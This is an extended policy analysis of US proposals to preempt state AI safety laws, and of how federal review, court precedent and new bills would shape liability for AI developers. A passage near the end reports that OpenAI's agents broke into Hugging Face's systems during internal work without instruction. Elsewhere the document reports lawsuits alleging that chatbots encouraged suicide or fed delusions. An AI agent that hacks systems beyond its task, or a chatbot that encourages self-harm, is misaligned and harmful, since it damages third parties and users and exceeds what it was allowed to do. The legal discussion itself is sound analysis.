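The White House framework of March 2026 has the vaguest wording. It asks Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to keep states out of areas "better suited to the Federal Government", as Lennett reported. Neither phrase specifies a subject area. Someone would have to weigh costs against benefits for each law, since even a cheap filing might be an undue burden if it served no purpose, and an expensive audit might not be if it prevented an attack. A political outline doesn't need to be precise, but a statute that copied this wording would leave most of the decision to judges or an agency.

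Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would not let any state "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does to a model before releasing it, including choosing training goals, training the model, fine-tuning it (adjusting it with further training) and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

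The word "any" extends the draft's preemption clause to every AI model, while its safety duties apply only to developers of frontier models. A company that trained a small model to screen job applicants would be free of state rules on how to build it without taking on any federal safety duties.

The draft leaves in place generally applicable laws, common-law remedies and state rules on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment. The line between development and deployment is not always clear, because a company may have to retrain its model to comply with a state rule on how the released product must behave.

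The July bill no longer uses development as the test for which state laws it overrides. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports.

Oddly, the clause covers the three areas in which states have passed fairly light rules (disclosure, audits and incident reporting) but does not mention heavier rules. A state could apparently require every developer to keep a working way to shut its models down, but could not make the developer hire an outsider to check the shutdown mechanism or report when it failed. A company might argue that Congress meant to bar states generally from imposing substantive obligations on developers over training or release, because the savings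 clause protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no such obligations. The better reading is probably that this condition limits the savings clause and does not widen the ban, but a court would have to decide.

The bill also does not define "new". The word could mean any obligation that a state imposes after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would all stay in force. Or it could mean any obligation beyond those in federal law, in which case existing state laws would be overridden too. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the wider meaning, since it names those three laws as targets. The bill's ban on enforcing state requirements as well as adopting them also supports it. But the summary is not part of the statute, and California's lawyers would surely argue for the narrower meaning.

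Incident reporting is the broadest of the three areas. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not the model is a frontier model or the incident is catastrophic. The federal bill could therefore override a state law that made developers report cases in which a chatbot led an adult to self-harm, even though the bill itself would not require such reports. A similar law about children would survive, because the bill protects state rules for minors.

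The July bill's preemption has no sunset clause either. The sponsors considerably narrowed the subjects it would cover after June, but states would lose authority over the remaining subjects permanently instead of for three years.

Trahan's November revision would turn Section 9(b) into a floor. She has published only a summary, so there is no exact wording to test yet.

Deleting the preemption clause would not be enough to protect state laws. Courts sometimes find that a federal law overrides state law by implication, because the two conflict or because federal rules are so extensive that they leave the states no room. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement that used a version of this theory against laws like Colorado's original AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law,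 according to Broadband Breakfast. A bill meant to set a minimum standard should therefore include a clause preserving stronger state laws.

### The slaughterhouse case

The June draft uses the phrase "specifically regulating," which appears in no existing preemption statute, so a court would have to interpret the phrase by comparing it with other preemption clauses. Bullock places it between two known formulas. The broad one overrides any state law "relating to" a subject, which can include a law that merely refers to it. The narrow one comes from the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email, and overrides a state law only if that law "expressly regulates" the subject. Under the narrow formula, a judge checks whether the state law names the forbidden subject.

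Bullock expects courts to apply a functional test, which looks beyond the wording of a state law to its practical effect. His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. A federal statute barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs on humane grounds. The ban applied to sales, which happen after slaughter, but the Court held that it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", since a slaughterhouse that cannot sell the meat has to change how it handles the animals. If sales bans were exempt, a state could impose any slaughterhouse rule by rewriting it as a ban on sales.

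A state rule on released AI products could work in the same way. Suppose a state forbids chatbots from encouraging self-harm when they talk to minors. The rule applies to a product already on the market, so it seems to fit the June draft's exception for activities after deployment. The company might comply by verifying ages or by adding a filter that checks each reply, and neither step changes the model. But if the filters miss too much and only retraining would work, the rule in effect regulates development, and a court could strike it down. The case would then depend on whether the company could comply without retraining the model, and the company challenging the law would hold most of the evidence.

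Courts may not go this far. Bullock acknowledges that the clauses in the cases he relies on were broader than "specifically regulating", and he thinks the exception for deployment would save some laws that affect development indirectly. The draft's findings describe its purpose as overriding state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, which suggests that a law aimed at something else should survive. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* also reads the clause narrowly.

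*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's own office, the June draft would override two California laws on other subjects: AB 2013, under which developers must post a summary of the data they trained a model on, and parts of SB 942, which deals with watermarks on AI-generated content. That makes it hard to defend some commentators' argument that the draft would override only the three frontier safety laws and future laws like them.

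### Four state laws under the four formulas

The table below compares SB 53 and AB 2013 with Texas's TRAIGA and Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. TRAIGA, among other things, bans developing an AI system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. The Idaho act is one of many state laws meant to protect minors who use chatbots. The column for the June draft mostly follows Bullock and Trahan's office. The other columns are readings of the available wording, which no court has interpreted.

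| | "Undue burdens" (White House) | "Specifically regulating the development" (June draft) | "New substantive obligations" (July bill) | Floor (November summary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Uncertain | Falls, though its rules on released models might survive | Sponsors intend most of it to fall, but "new" is uncertain | Stricter duties survive and weaker ones fall |
| California AB 2013 | Uncertain | Falls | Probably survives, since it is not about catastrophic risk | Probably survives |
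| Texas TRAIGA, bans on development | Uncertain | Almost certainly fall | Survive | Probably survive |
| Idaho chatbot law | Uncertain, because it singles out AI | Uncertain, and may depend on whether companies must retrain models | Survives under the exception for minors | Probably survives |

Every entry in the "undue burdens" column is uncertain because the formula doesn't specify which subjects it covers. Even the Idaho law is not clearly safe from preemption. The White House wants to preserve laws of "general applicability" that protect children, but a law about chatbots is arguably not generally applicable.

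The June draft's most puzzling effect would have been to override state laws that have little to do with frontier safety. It would have overridden Texas's ban on building systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and the draft's own safety provisions, which concern catastrophic risk, would not have replaced that ban. Bullock writes that the draft would almost certainly have overridden other laws too, including Colorado's new AI law and some California privacy rules on automated decisions.

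The July bill could override part of a state law and leave the rest in force. SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers would probably survive because they are not disclosures by a developer. That is fortunate, because the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. The federal law would also override only part of Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, if he passed it next year. It would override the bill's requirements for public safety plans and incident reports on either reading of "new", because the Utah law would come after the federal one. The bill's child protection plans, which applied to chatbots with a million monthly users, would survive, and its right for whistleblowers to sue probably would too.

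### The verdict on the June draft

Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI publicly introduced so far, but still judged it "net-negative" as written. His main concern was losing the stronger laws he expects states to pass between 2027 and 2029. Congress might instead lock in a 2026 framework that was good for its time but inadequate later.

He also thought the exchange made little political sense. Laws that protect children from chatbots have powerful supporters, and the draft would have put some of those laws at risk in return for frontier safety rules that did nothing for children. He expected an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community and many child safety advocates to support the bill or stay neutral if its sponsors could clearly show that it overrode only equivalent state laws.

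The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, so the framework would have become permanent only if Congress renewed it. Congress might have done so, since companies used to a single rule would have lobbied hard to keep it, but otherwise the states would have regained their authority. Three years without new state laws could still be a serious loss if the risks grow as fast as Bullock expects.

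The 203 state legislators who signed the June letter against the draft, including Fiefia, predicted that the technology industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", as Broadband Breakfast reported. *National Meat* shows what such a lawsuit could look like. A state might spend years defending its law even if it won, and other legislatures might avoid the subject while they waited.

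*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the sponsors wrote, when they released the discussion draft, that it "isn't a final product". Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, but the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

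The July bill was a more substantial answer. Its preemption matches "the governance functions the Act occupies", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, cosponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers and civil society advocates with improving the text and presented its uniform standards as the alternative to fifty sets of state rules.

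The sponsors also left the states a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could opt in to receive companies' reports and then sue a developer for breaking the federal rules, unless the U.S. attorney general had already sued over the same violation. This would help if the Justice Department lost interest in enforcing the rules, but states could enforce only the standards that Congress and the Commerce Department had set, even if those standards were too low.

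The July bill comes close to the exchange Bullock had called very reasonable, but his verdict does not automatically apply to it. The bill would not override Texas's ban or the children's chatbot laws, but states would permanently lose the power to write stronger rules in the three areas it covers. Someone who shares Bullock's forecast for 2027 to 2029 could still reasonably reject the bill unless its federal duties were strong enough to make up for that loss.

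### State rules can end before federal rules begin

A federal law could end state protections before its own are working. It can override a state law on the day it takes effect, but officials still have to write rules and license auditors, and the auditors need methods for judging a model's safety. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" during the years when Congress stalled, according to Roll Call.

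The July bill has this problem, since Section 9 has no delayed start. If the President signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the timetable would be as follows, assuming that the sponsors are right about "new":

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | States could no longer enforce their rules on safety frameworks |
| 28 August 2027 | Deadline for Commerce to set minimum requirements for federal frameworks and rules for licensing IVOs |
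| 1 March 2028 | Deadline for existing large developers to publish federal frameworks and hire their first compliance auditors |

For up to a year, then, no frontier law would penalize a developer for abandoning its safety framework, although a general law against deceptive statements might. Most companies would probably leave their published frameworks in place, but one that wanted to weaken its framework would have a good opportunity to do so.

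The loss on audits would be smaller, because no state audit requirement for frontier developers is in force yet. Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, about when a federal law passed in early 2027 would require the first compliance audits.

Those dates also assume that Commerce meets its deadlines, which can be tight. The June draft, for example, would have given Commerce 60 days to set up CAISI as a separate body and three more months to appoint its director, who would license the auditors. That could have left about seven months to propose rules, take public comments, publish final rules and license the first auditors before developers had to hire one.

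Delay would have been especially harmful under the June draft because its audit section and preemption clause both expired three years after enactment. If audits had begun on time, developers would have faced them for two of those years. A one-year delay would have left only one year of audits, while preemption still lasted for three.

It is also unclear whether enough qualified auditors exist, or whether they know what to measure. The July bill would require each applicant for an IVO license to propose its own benchmarks and methods, so the government would not start with a standard test. The bill would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether there are enough licensed IVOs to meet demand, which suggests that the sponsors are not sure there will be.

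### Matching, delaying and ending preemption

One remedy is one-to-one preemption, in which the federal law overrides state rules only on subjects it regulates itself. For example, Bullock suggested in 2025 that a federal law with transparency rules and whistleblower protections could override the matching sections of SB 53 and nothing else. The July bill is close to this, and Congress could bring it closer by limiting the incident-reporting area to the incidents that companies must report under federal law and by defining "new".

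One-to-one preemption requires a federal rule to cover the same subject as the state rule it replaces, but the federal rule can be weaker. For example, a 15-day federal deadline for incident reports could replace New York's 72-hour rule. One-to-one preemption also doesn't prevent the year-long gap in which neither rule applies.

Congress could close that gap by delaying preemption until the federal rules are working. State rules on frameworks could lapse when the federal frameworks are due, and state rules on audits could lapse once licensed auditors have filed their first reports. Neither House text does this. Companies would have to follow both sets of rules during the delay, but the extra burden should be modest because the state laws are so similar to each other and to the federal bills. A delay would also give companies that want a single rulebook a reason to help Commerce finish its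 work. The trigger should be a public event, such as the filing of an audit report, because an official with the power to declare the federal system ready might do so too early.

A sunset clause protects against a federal standard that goes out of date. It works best if only the preemption expires. In the June draft, the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired on the same day as the preemption, so members who wanted to keep those duties would have had to negotiate for them again, and companies could have asked for more preemption in return. If the talks had failed, the country would have been left with state laws that had not changed for three years.

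The June draft also barred states from "establishing" a law during those years. A legislature might therefore have been unable to pass a law in the second year that would take effect after the third. It would have had to wait for the preemption to end before starting the legislative process, so some states could have gone well over three years without new protection. Congress could avoid this delay by barring only enforcement.

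### Who decides which law is more protective

A federal floor solves several of these problems. Stronger state rules stay in force while Commerce writes the federal ones, so the gap is much smaller, and states can respond if the federal standard becomes outdated. But someone has to decide which state rules are stronger.

Comparing state and federal law one duty at a time removes part of the difficulty. New York's 72-hour deadline would survive because it is stricter than a 15-day federal one. New York's law does not require audits, but that would not matter because federal audits would apply there anyway. If a court instead had to judge each state law as a whole, it might strike down a strict deadline because the rest of the law was weak.

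Some state and federal duties differ in kind, however. The July bill lets developers remove details from their published reports to protect public safety or national security. If a state instead required full publication of tests on whether a model can help design a weapon, the public would learn more about the developer's precautions, but an attacker might also learn from the tests. People who care equally about safety could disagree about which rule protects the public better.

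Who makes the decision also matters. The Commerce Department could build expertise and give one answer for the whole country. But it reports to a White House that called Utah's bill "unfixable", and a hostile administration could use the power to turn a federal minimum into a maximum. Courts are more independent but slower, and they can disagree with each other. Congress could reduce the risk by making the company prove that a state rule is less protective and letting the rule stand in close cases. Trahan's summary leaves all of this to the bill's full text.

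### Whether a floor gives industry what it wants

Technology companies now fight state bills one at a time, and they do not always win. CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Broadband Breakfast reported that he signed it anyway. A federal floor would not end these fights, because any state could still go beyond it.

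A floor also gives companies little in return for the new federal duties. It overrides only weaker state laws, which a company that meets the federal standard would usually satisfy already. The main benefit would be less paperwork, such as fewer separate filings with state agencies. Companies would still have to keep track of which state has the strictest law.

The result might still be close to one national rule. A developer that sells the same model everywhere will often find it easiest to follow the strictest rule everywhere, as it can already do with the three frontier laws. The industry would get much of the uniformity it asks for, but the strictest state legislature would set the standard. Companies that mainly want to avoid duplicated work could accept that, but only a federal ceiling would satisfy those that mainly want to avoid stronger rules.

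Making the federal standard a floor creates a political problem for Trahan's revision. Preemption brought Obernolte into the negotiations, and a floor removes most of its value to the companies that want it. She could offer them a smaller concession by requiring every state to accept the federal incident report or framework as proof of compliance wherever its own rule requires the same information. A state could still demand an earlier deadline or an extra test, but the company would prepare the common part only once.

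## Whether passing federal review protects a company in court

A federal law could make it harder for an injured person to win damages from an AI developer, even if it left every state safety statute in force. If Congress barred states from imposing their own safety requirements, a court might count a jury's verdict as one of those requirements. Without such a clause, a court might still find that a lawsuit conflicts with a choice federal regulators made. If the case does reach a jury, the company can argue that passing federal review shows it took reasonable care.

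Judges would look to five Supreme Court decisions about medical devices, cars and a drug for guidance. In each, a company that had satisfied federal regulators tried to block a lawsuit by an injured person or a bereaved family.

### A limited review and a full one

In 1990 Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. She sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. The company argued that federal law forbids any state "requirement" for a medical device that is "different from" the federal ones. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* cites that provision of federal law as a rare example of preemption nearly as broad as the 2025 AI moratorium, and notes that it comes with an unusually intricate system of federal regulation.

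Lohr's pacemaker had gone through little of that system. Medtronic only had to show that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent an average of about 20 hours on this kind of review and about 1,200 hours on a full one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims proceed because the FDA had compared the pacemaker with older devices but never decided whether its design was safe. A jury that found the design unsafe would therefore not contradict any federal requirement.

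Charles Riegel sued Medtronic after one of its catheters burst in his artery during a heart procedure. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval, which required Medtronic to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness and to get permission for any design change that affected safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that his claims were barred by a federal clause that blocks state device requirements that differ from the FDA's. A verdict that the catheter should have been safer would have imposed such a requirement. Justice Antonin Scalia added that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Riegel could still have sued if Medtronic had broken the FDA's own rules.

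Medtronic therefore lost under the clause after a limited review and won after a full one. A review protected the company only if it settled the question that the plaintiff wanted a jury to answer.

### When federal rules leave a choice

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Alexis Geier could not sue Honda for failing to install a driver's airbag in her 1987 Accord. She had been wearing her seat belt when the car hit a tree. The federal standard for that year required only some new cars to have airbags or another automatic restraint. The car safety statute had a savings clause, which said that complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law. The Court barred the claim anyway because the Transportation Department had deliberately sought a mix of devices and a gradual introduction, partly to avoid a public backlash,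 and a state rule requiring Honda to install airbags would have defeated that plan.

In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court unanimously let a family sue despite a similar federal standard. Thanh Williamson died in a collision while wearing a lap belt in an inner rear seat of a Mazda minivan. The standard let manufacturers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt there, and Mazda had chosen the cheaper lap belt. The department had left the choice open mainly because it doubted that the safer belt was worth its cost, not because it wanted a variety of belts. Federal regulators weigh costs when they write almost any standard, so if that were enough to block lawsuits, nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum.

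In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Diana Levine sued the drugmaker Wyeth after losing part of her arm to gangrene. A clinician had injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug by a risky method, which the FDA-approved label warned about but did not forbid. Wyeth argued that it could not obey both the FDA and a Vermont jury. The Supreme Court disagreed, because FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards. The FDA had also declared that its approval of a label overrode such lawsuits, but the Court gave this declaration no weight because the agency had reversed its earlier position without letting the states or the public comment.

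| | What federal regulators had done | Could the plaintiff sue? |
|---|---|---|
| *Lohr* (1996) | Compared a pacemaker with older devices | Yes |
| *Geier* (2000) | Deliberately sought a mix of restraints in new cars | No |
| *Riegel* (2008) | Approved a catheter's specific design after full review | No |
| *Wyeth* (2009) | Approved a label that the company could strengthen | Yes |
| *Williamson* (2011) | Allowed two seat belts, mainly because of cost | Yes |

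### What the cases imply for a frontier law

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would write its own safety framework and hire an auditor, but no federal official would have to approve a model's design before release. That is much closer to the review of the pacemaker in Lohr than to the review of the catheter in Riegel. But under a licensing system like the one officials considered after Mythos, regulators might examine each model's safeguards and forbid changes without permission. A developer could then plausibly argue that regulators had already decided what the safeguards should be.

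A developer would also struggle to use Wyeth's argument that it could not comply with both federal and state law. A rule about safety plans and incident reports doesn't stop a company from adding a filter or delaying a release. The argument would be stronger if a federal order told the company exactly which safeguards to use. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), for example, the Court protected makers of generic drugs from lawsuits over their warnings because federal law required them to copy the brand-name label.

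*Geier* would probably be more useful to AI companies. The frontier bills let each developer choose its own tests and safeguards, so a company sued for leaving one out could argue that Congress wanted developers to try different approaches. The plaintiff would cite *Williamson* and respond that letting developers choose doesn't prove Congress meant to protect every choice. The court would then look for evidence of what Congress was trying to achieve. If the statute's stated purpose included the White House phrase "minimally burdensome national standard", the company could argue that a verdict demanding more than the minimum would defeat that purpose.

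An ordinary savings clause might not preserve damages claims, because the car safety statute had one and Geier still lost. Congress could state that neither the law nor the rules under it imply any limit on those claims. It could also leave the language about minimal burdens out of the findings.

A thin federal review does not necessarily protect a company in court when Congress leaves room for interpretation. But Congress could write that nobody may sue a developer that has filed a safety plan, and a court would ordinarily have to apply that wording even if nobody in the government had read the plan.

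Neither House text would protect a developer in court for passing federal review. The June draft expressly preserved common-law remedies, and most injury claims would fall outside the July bill's narrower preemption clause. The July bill might still block a claim that a developer should have warned the public about a catastrophic risk, because its preemption clause covers disclosures of such risks. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court treated a duty enforced through damages as a state requirement, so the developer could argue that the claim was preempted unless the bill's savings clause clearly protected it.

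### Compliance as evidence of reasonable care

Most lawsuits would probably survive a thin federal law, so its effect on juries matters. In most states, a company can use its compliance with a safety statute as evidence that it was careful (a regulatory compliance defence), but a jury can still find that a reasonable company would have done more. Some states give compliance more weight. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk, although the plaintiff can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate.

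Suppose a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, and the developer tells the jury that it passed a federal audit two months earlier. If the auditor only checked that the company had followed its own plan, the plaintiff's lawyer can explain that nobody tested whether the plan was any good. Some jurors will still be impressed that the audit was federal, but nobody knows how many, because no frontier developer has yet offered such an audit to a jury.

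A baseline can also help plaintiffs. A published framework gives them a standard to hold the company to, and in many states breaking a safety statute can by itself establish carelessness. Incident reports may show that the developer knew about a problem before it hurt someone. At a Senate hearing in September, Chris Painter, head of the research group METR, asked for more public disclosure about AI incidents, while Senator Josh Hawley pressed for liability. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, describes the hearing as a contest between hard liability and voluntary commitments. Mandatory disclosure is neither, and it would supply much of the evidence plaintiffs need to establish the liability Hawley wants.

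The drawback is that a company's lawyers will advise it to promise less if every promise in its framework can become evidence against it. That is another reason for minimum quality rules like those in the June draft.

### What "generally applicable" would keep

The White House framework would leave generally applicable law in place, so an injured person could in principle still sue a developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* argues that this would protect injured people less than it seems, because those laws would survive only as long as states did not amend them to single out AI. If a court ruled that a chatbot is not a product, for example, a state legislature might pass a law saying that it is, but the federal statute could override the new law because it mentions AI.

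*Just Security* also accuses AI companies of telling legislators that existing law already covers AI, then telling judges that it does not fit. The charge has some force against a company that says its chatbot is not a product, but less against one that accepts that negligence law applies and says it was careful.

The problem could extend to judge-made law. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that courts should adapt negligence law to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build other products on. One proposal is to borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. This would help a plaintiff who cannot find out which training decision caused the harm. But a company could object that a negligence rule for foundation models is no longer generally applicable.

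LawAI found no case that helps much in determining what the phrase would mean for AI, and it expects courts to disagree. Its example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which prohibits copying a musician's voice with any technology, though legislators clearly passed it because of AI. A savings clause could avoid most of this difficulty if it named negligence and product liability and allowed states to adapt both to AI.

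### The defences in the chatbot cases

A federal law might incidentally settle questions raised in the pending lawsuits against chatbot companies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed an intense bond with a Character.AI chatbot (AI Frontiers, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, 2025). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed much of the case to proceed. She treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims focused on specific design features, and she declined to hold at that stage that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

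That ruling does not bind other courts, and OpenAI is contesting the same point in California. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and if the court agrees, the product liability claims could fail, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The article predicts that appeals courts will take up the question before the end of the decade. On 16 October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

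Most rulings so far have decided whether a case can continue, not whether the company is liable. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His family alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI had objected that Adams's estate was already suing in state court, but the judge found the two cases different enough for both to proceed (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

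OpenAI has raised another defence in suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In one motion, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime.

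None of these defences depends on whether a company has passed a federal review. A thin federal law with a good savings clause would leave them unchanged, and plaintiffs could win or lose for the same reasons as before.

### Crimes by users and harm by agents

The White House framework would go further and stop states from penalizing developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". According to Just Security, this would protect developers when someone uses their models for fraud or other crimes, even if poor design made the misuse easy to foresee. If courts read "penalizing" to include awarding damages, OpenAI could cite the statute instead of having to persuade a judge that it owed the Florida victims no duty.

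The reason for such a rule is that a developer cannot supervise every user, and a general-purpose model will sometimes help a criminal, just as a search engine will. Ordinary negligence law already accounts for this, because liability depends on what the company could foresee and what precautions it could reasonably have taken. Under the White House rule, the company's liability would be the same whether it had ignored many warnings or none.

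The rule could also produce odd results in a case like the Soelberg killing. Adams's death resulted from her son's crime, so a company might use it to defeat her estate's claim. His suicide was not a crime against anyone else, so his estate would have a better chance of recovering damages than hers.

The rule fits AI agents even less well. An agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code or logging into websites, often without anyone checking each step. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal work. No outside user had told them to, so there was no third party to blame.

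Existing law is hard to apply to such cases for a different reason. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000, but generally only over intentional access, and OpenAI presumably did not intend the break-in. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's equivalent law, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI is contesting the suit and points out that it published a technical report and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards.

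Negligence law does not require intent, but AI agents complicate it too. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that experts at an October Capitol Hill event thought responsibility would be hardest to assign when several parties had modified an open model or when nobody intended the harm. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, was less troubled by the idea of an autonomous wrongdoer and said that lawyers are "coming for your company" rather than the model.

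Among other things, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". His suit might rest on general consumer protection law, but this request resembles a state requirement for an outside audit, which is one of the three areas the July bill reserves for federal law. If the FRONTIER Act were in force, a judge might let the suit continue but refuse that part of the order.

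### Bills that add liability

Several members of Congress want to create new rights to sue. On 7 October, Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers for harm by their agents. This matters for a company like Hugging Face, which never agreed to OpenAI's terms of service and was not using OpenAI's product when the agents broke in.

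Trahan is therefore sponsoring a federal baseline and a liability measure in separate texts. If Congress passed the baseline alone, members could say they had dealt with AI safety, and supporters of the CLAIM Act would have to win votes for it separately. Combining the two would avoid that risk, but she might lose Republican support for the baseline.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy, would extend the federal hacking law instead. Someone who knowingly runs an agent would be responsible if it recklessly caused damage through hacking. A developer that failed to add reasonable safeguards could face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold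 AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

The bill deals with the problem of intent, but the phrase "reasonable safeguards" would bring back the compliance defence. A developer that had passed a federal audit would surely argue that its safeguards were reasonable. That might be a fair answer if the audit was demanding, but a thin audit could weaken a law that was supposed to be strict, unless Congress said how much weight the audit should carry.

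Hawley had earlier introduced the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in September 2025. That act covers AI products more generally. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law, which would remove OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, at least for claims under the act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* reports that injured people, individually or as a group, and attorneys general could sue over defective design or missing warnings. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the act would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states provide stronger protections.

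Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act covers both liability and preemption. Developers could face claims for negligence, breach of warranty and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), a plaintiff would normally have to show that a safer design was available, unless the product's own design was "manifestly unreasonable". The draft would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

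These bills would still leave courts to divide blame among several companies. One company may have trained a model, another may have turned it into an agent, and a third may have given the agent its task. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that dividing blame is harder with open models. Europe is dealing with these questions sooner because a new EU product liability directive makes it easier, from this month, to claim compensation for defective AI.

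### Whether Congress should offer a safe harbour

Some proposals would deliberately protect companies from lawsuits by creating a safe harbour for those that meet certain conditions, such as passing an outside audit. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) calls this the "carrot", alongside the "stick" of ordinary lawsuits and the "net" of funds that pay victims without deciding who was at fault.

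The main argument for a safe harbour is that companies will do more to reduce risk if they get legal protection in return. Lawsuits are slow, victims may not be able to prove what went wrong, and a company cannot know in advance what a jury will consider careful. AI Frontiers published a commentary arguing that judges and state legislators lack the tools to manage AI risks consistently or fairly. A clear list of conditions for protection would let small companies know what they must do to qualify and give large ones a reason to accept audits.

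In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a fairly narrow safe harbour for AI developers. They would have received immunity only when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, used their products. They would also have had to publish key design specifications and a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits, according to PYMNTS. The idea was that a professional who knew a tool's limits could take responsibility for using it. That makes sense for a doctor checking a diagnosis, but it is much less help to a patient who never saw the model card.

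The main argument against immunity is that companies will do only what is required to get it. Hawley, who supports liability instead, told the September hearing that if developers knew they would have to pay for what their agents did, "maybe they pay a little bit more attention" to training them.

A hypothetical example shows when each side is right. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. A $5 million audit would reduce the chance to 4 percent, and adding a $10 million safeguard would reduce it to 2 percent. The company cares only about money. In one version, courts make it pay for all the harm it causes, and in the other, victims recover only a fifth.

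| Remaining chance of harm | No safe harbour | Full immunity after an audit | 40% lower damages after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts award the full harm | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Courts award a fifth of the harm | 5% | 4% | 4% |

When courts award the full harm, the audit saves the company $10 million in expected damages and the safeguard saves $20 million, so it pays for both. Immunity makes things worse in this case because the company then pays only for the audit. When courts award only a fifth of the harm, the audit saves $2 million and the safeguard $4 million, so without immunity the company buys neither. Immunity helps in this case because it gives the company a reason to buy the audit, which costs $5 million and now removes $10 million in expected damages.

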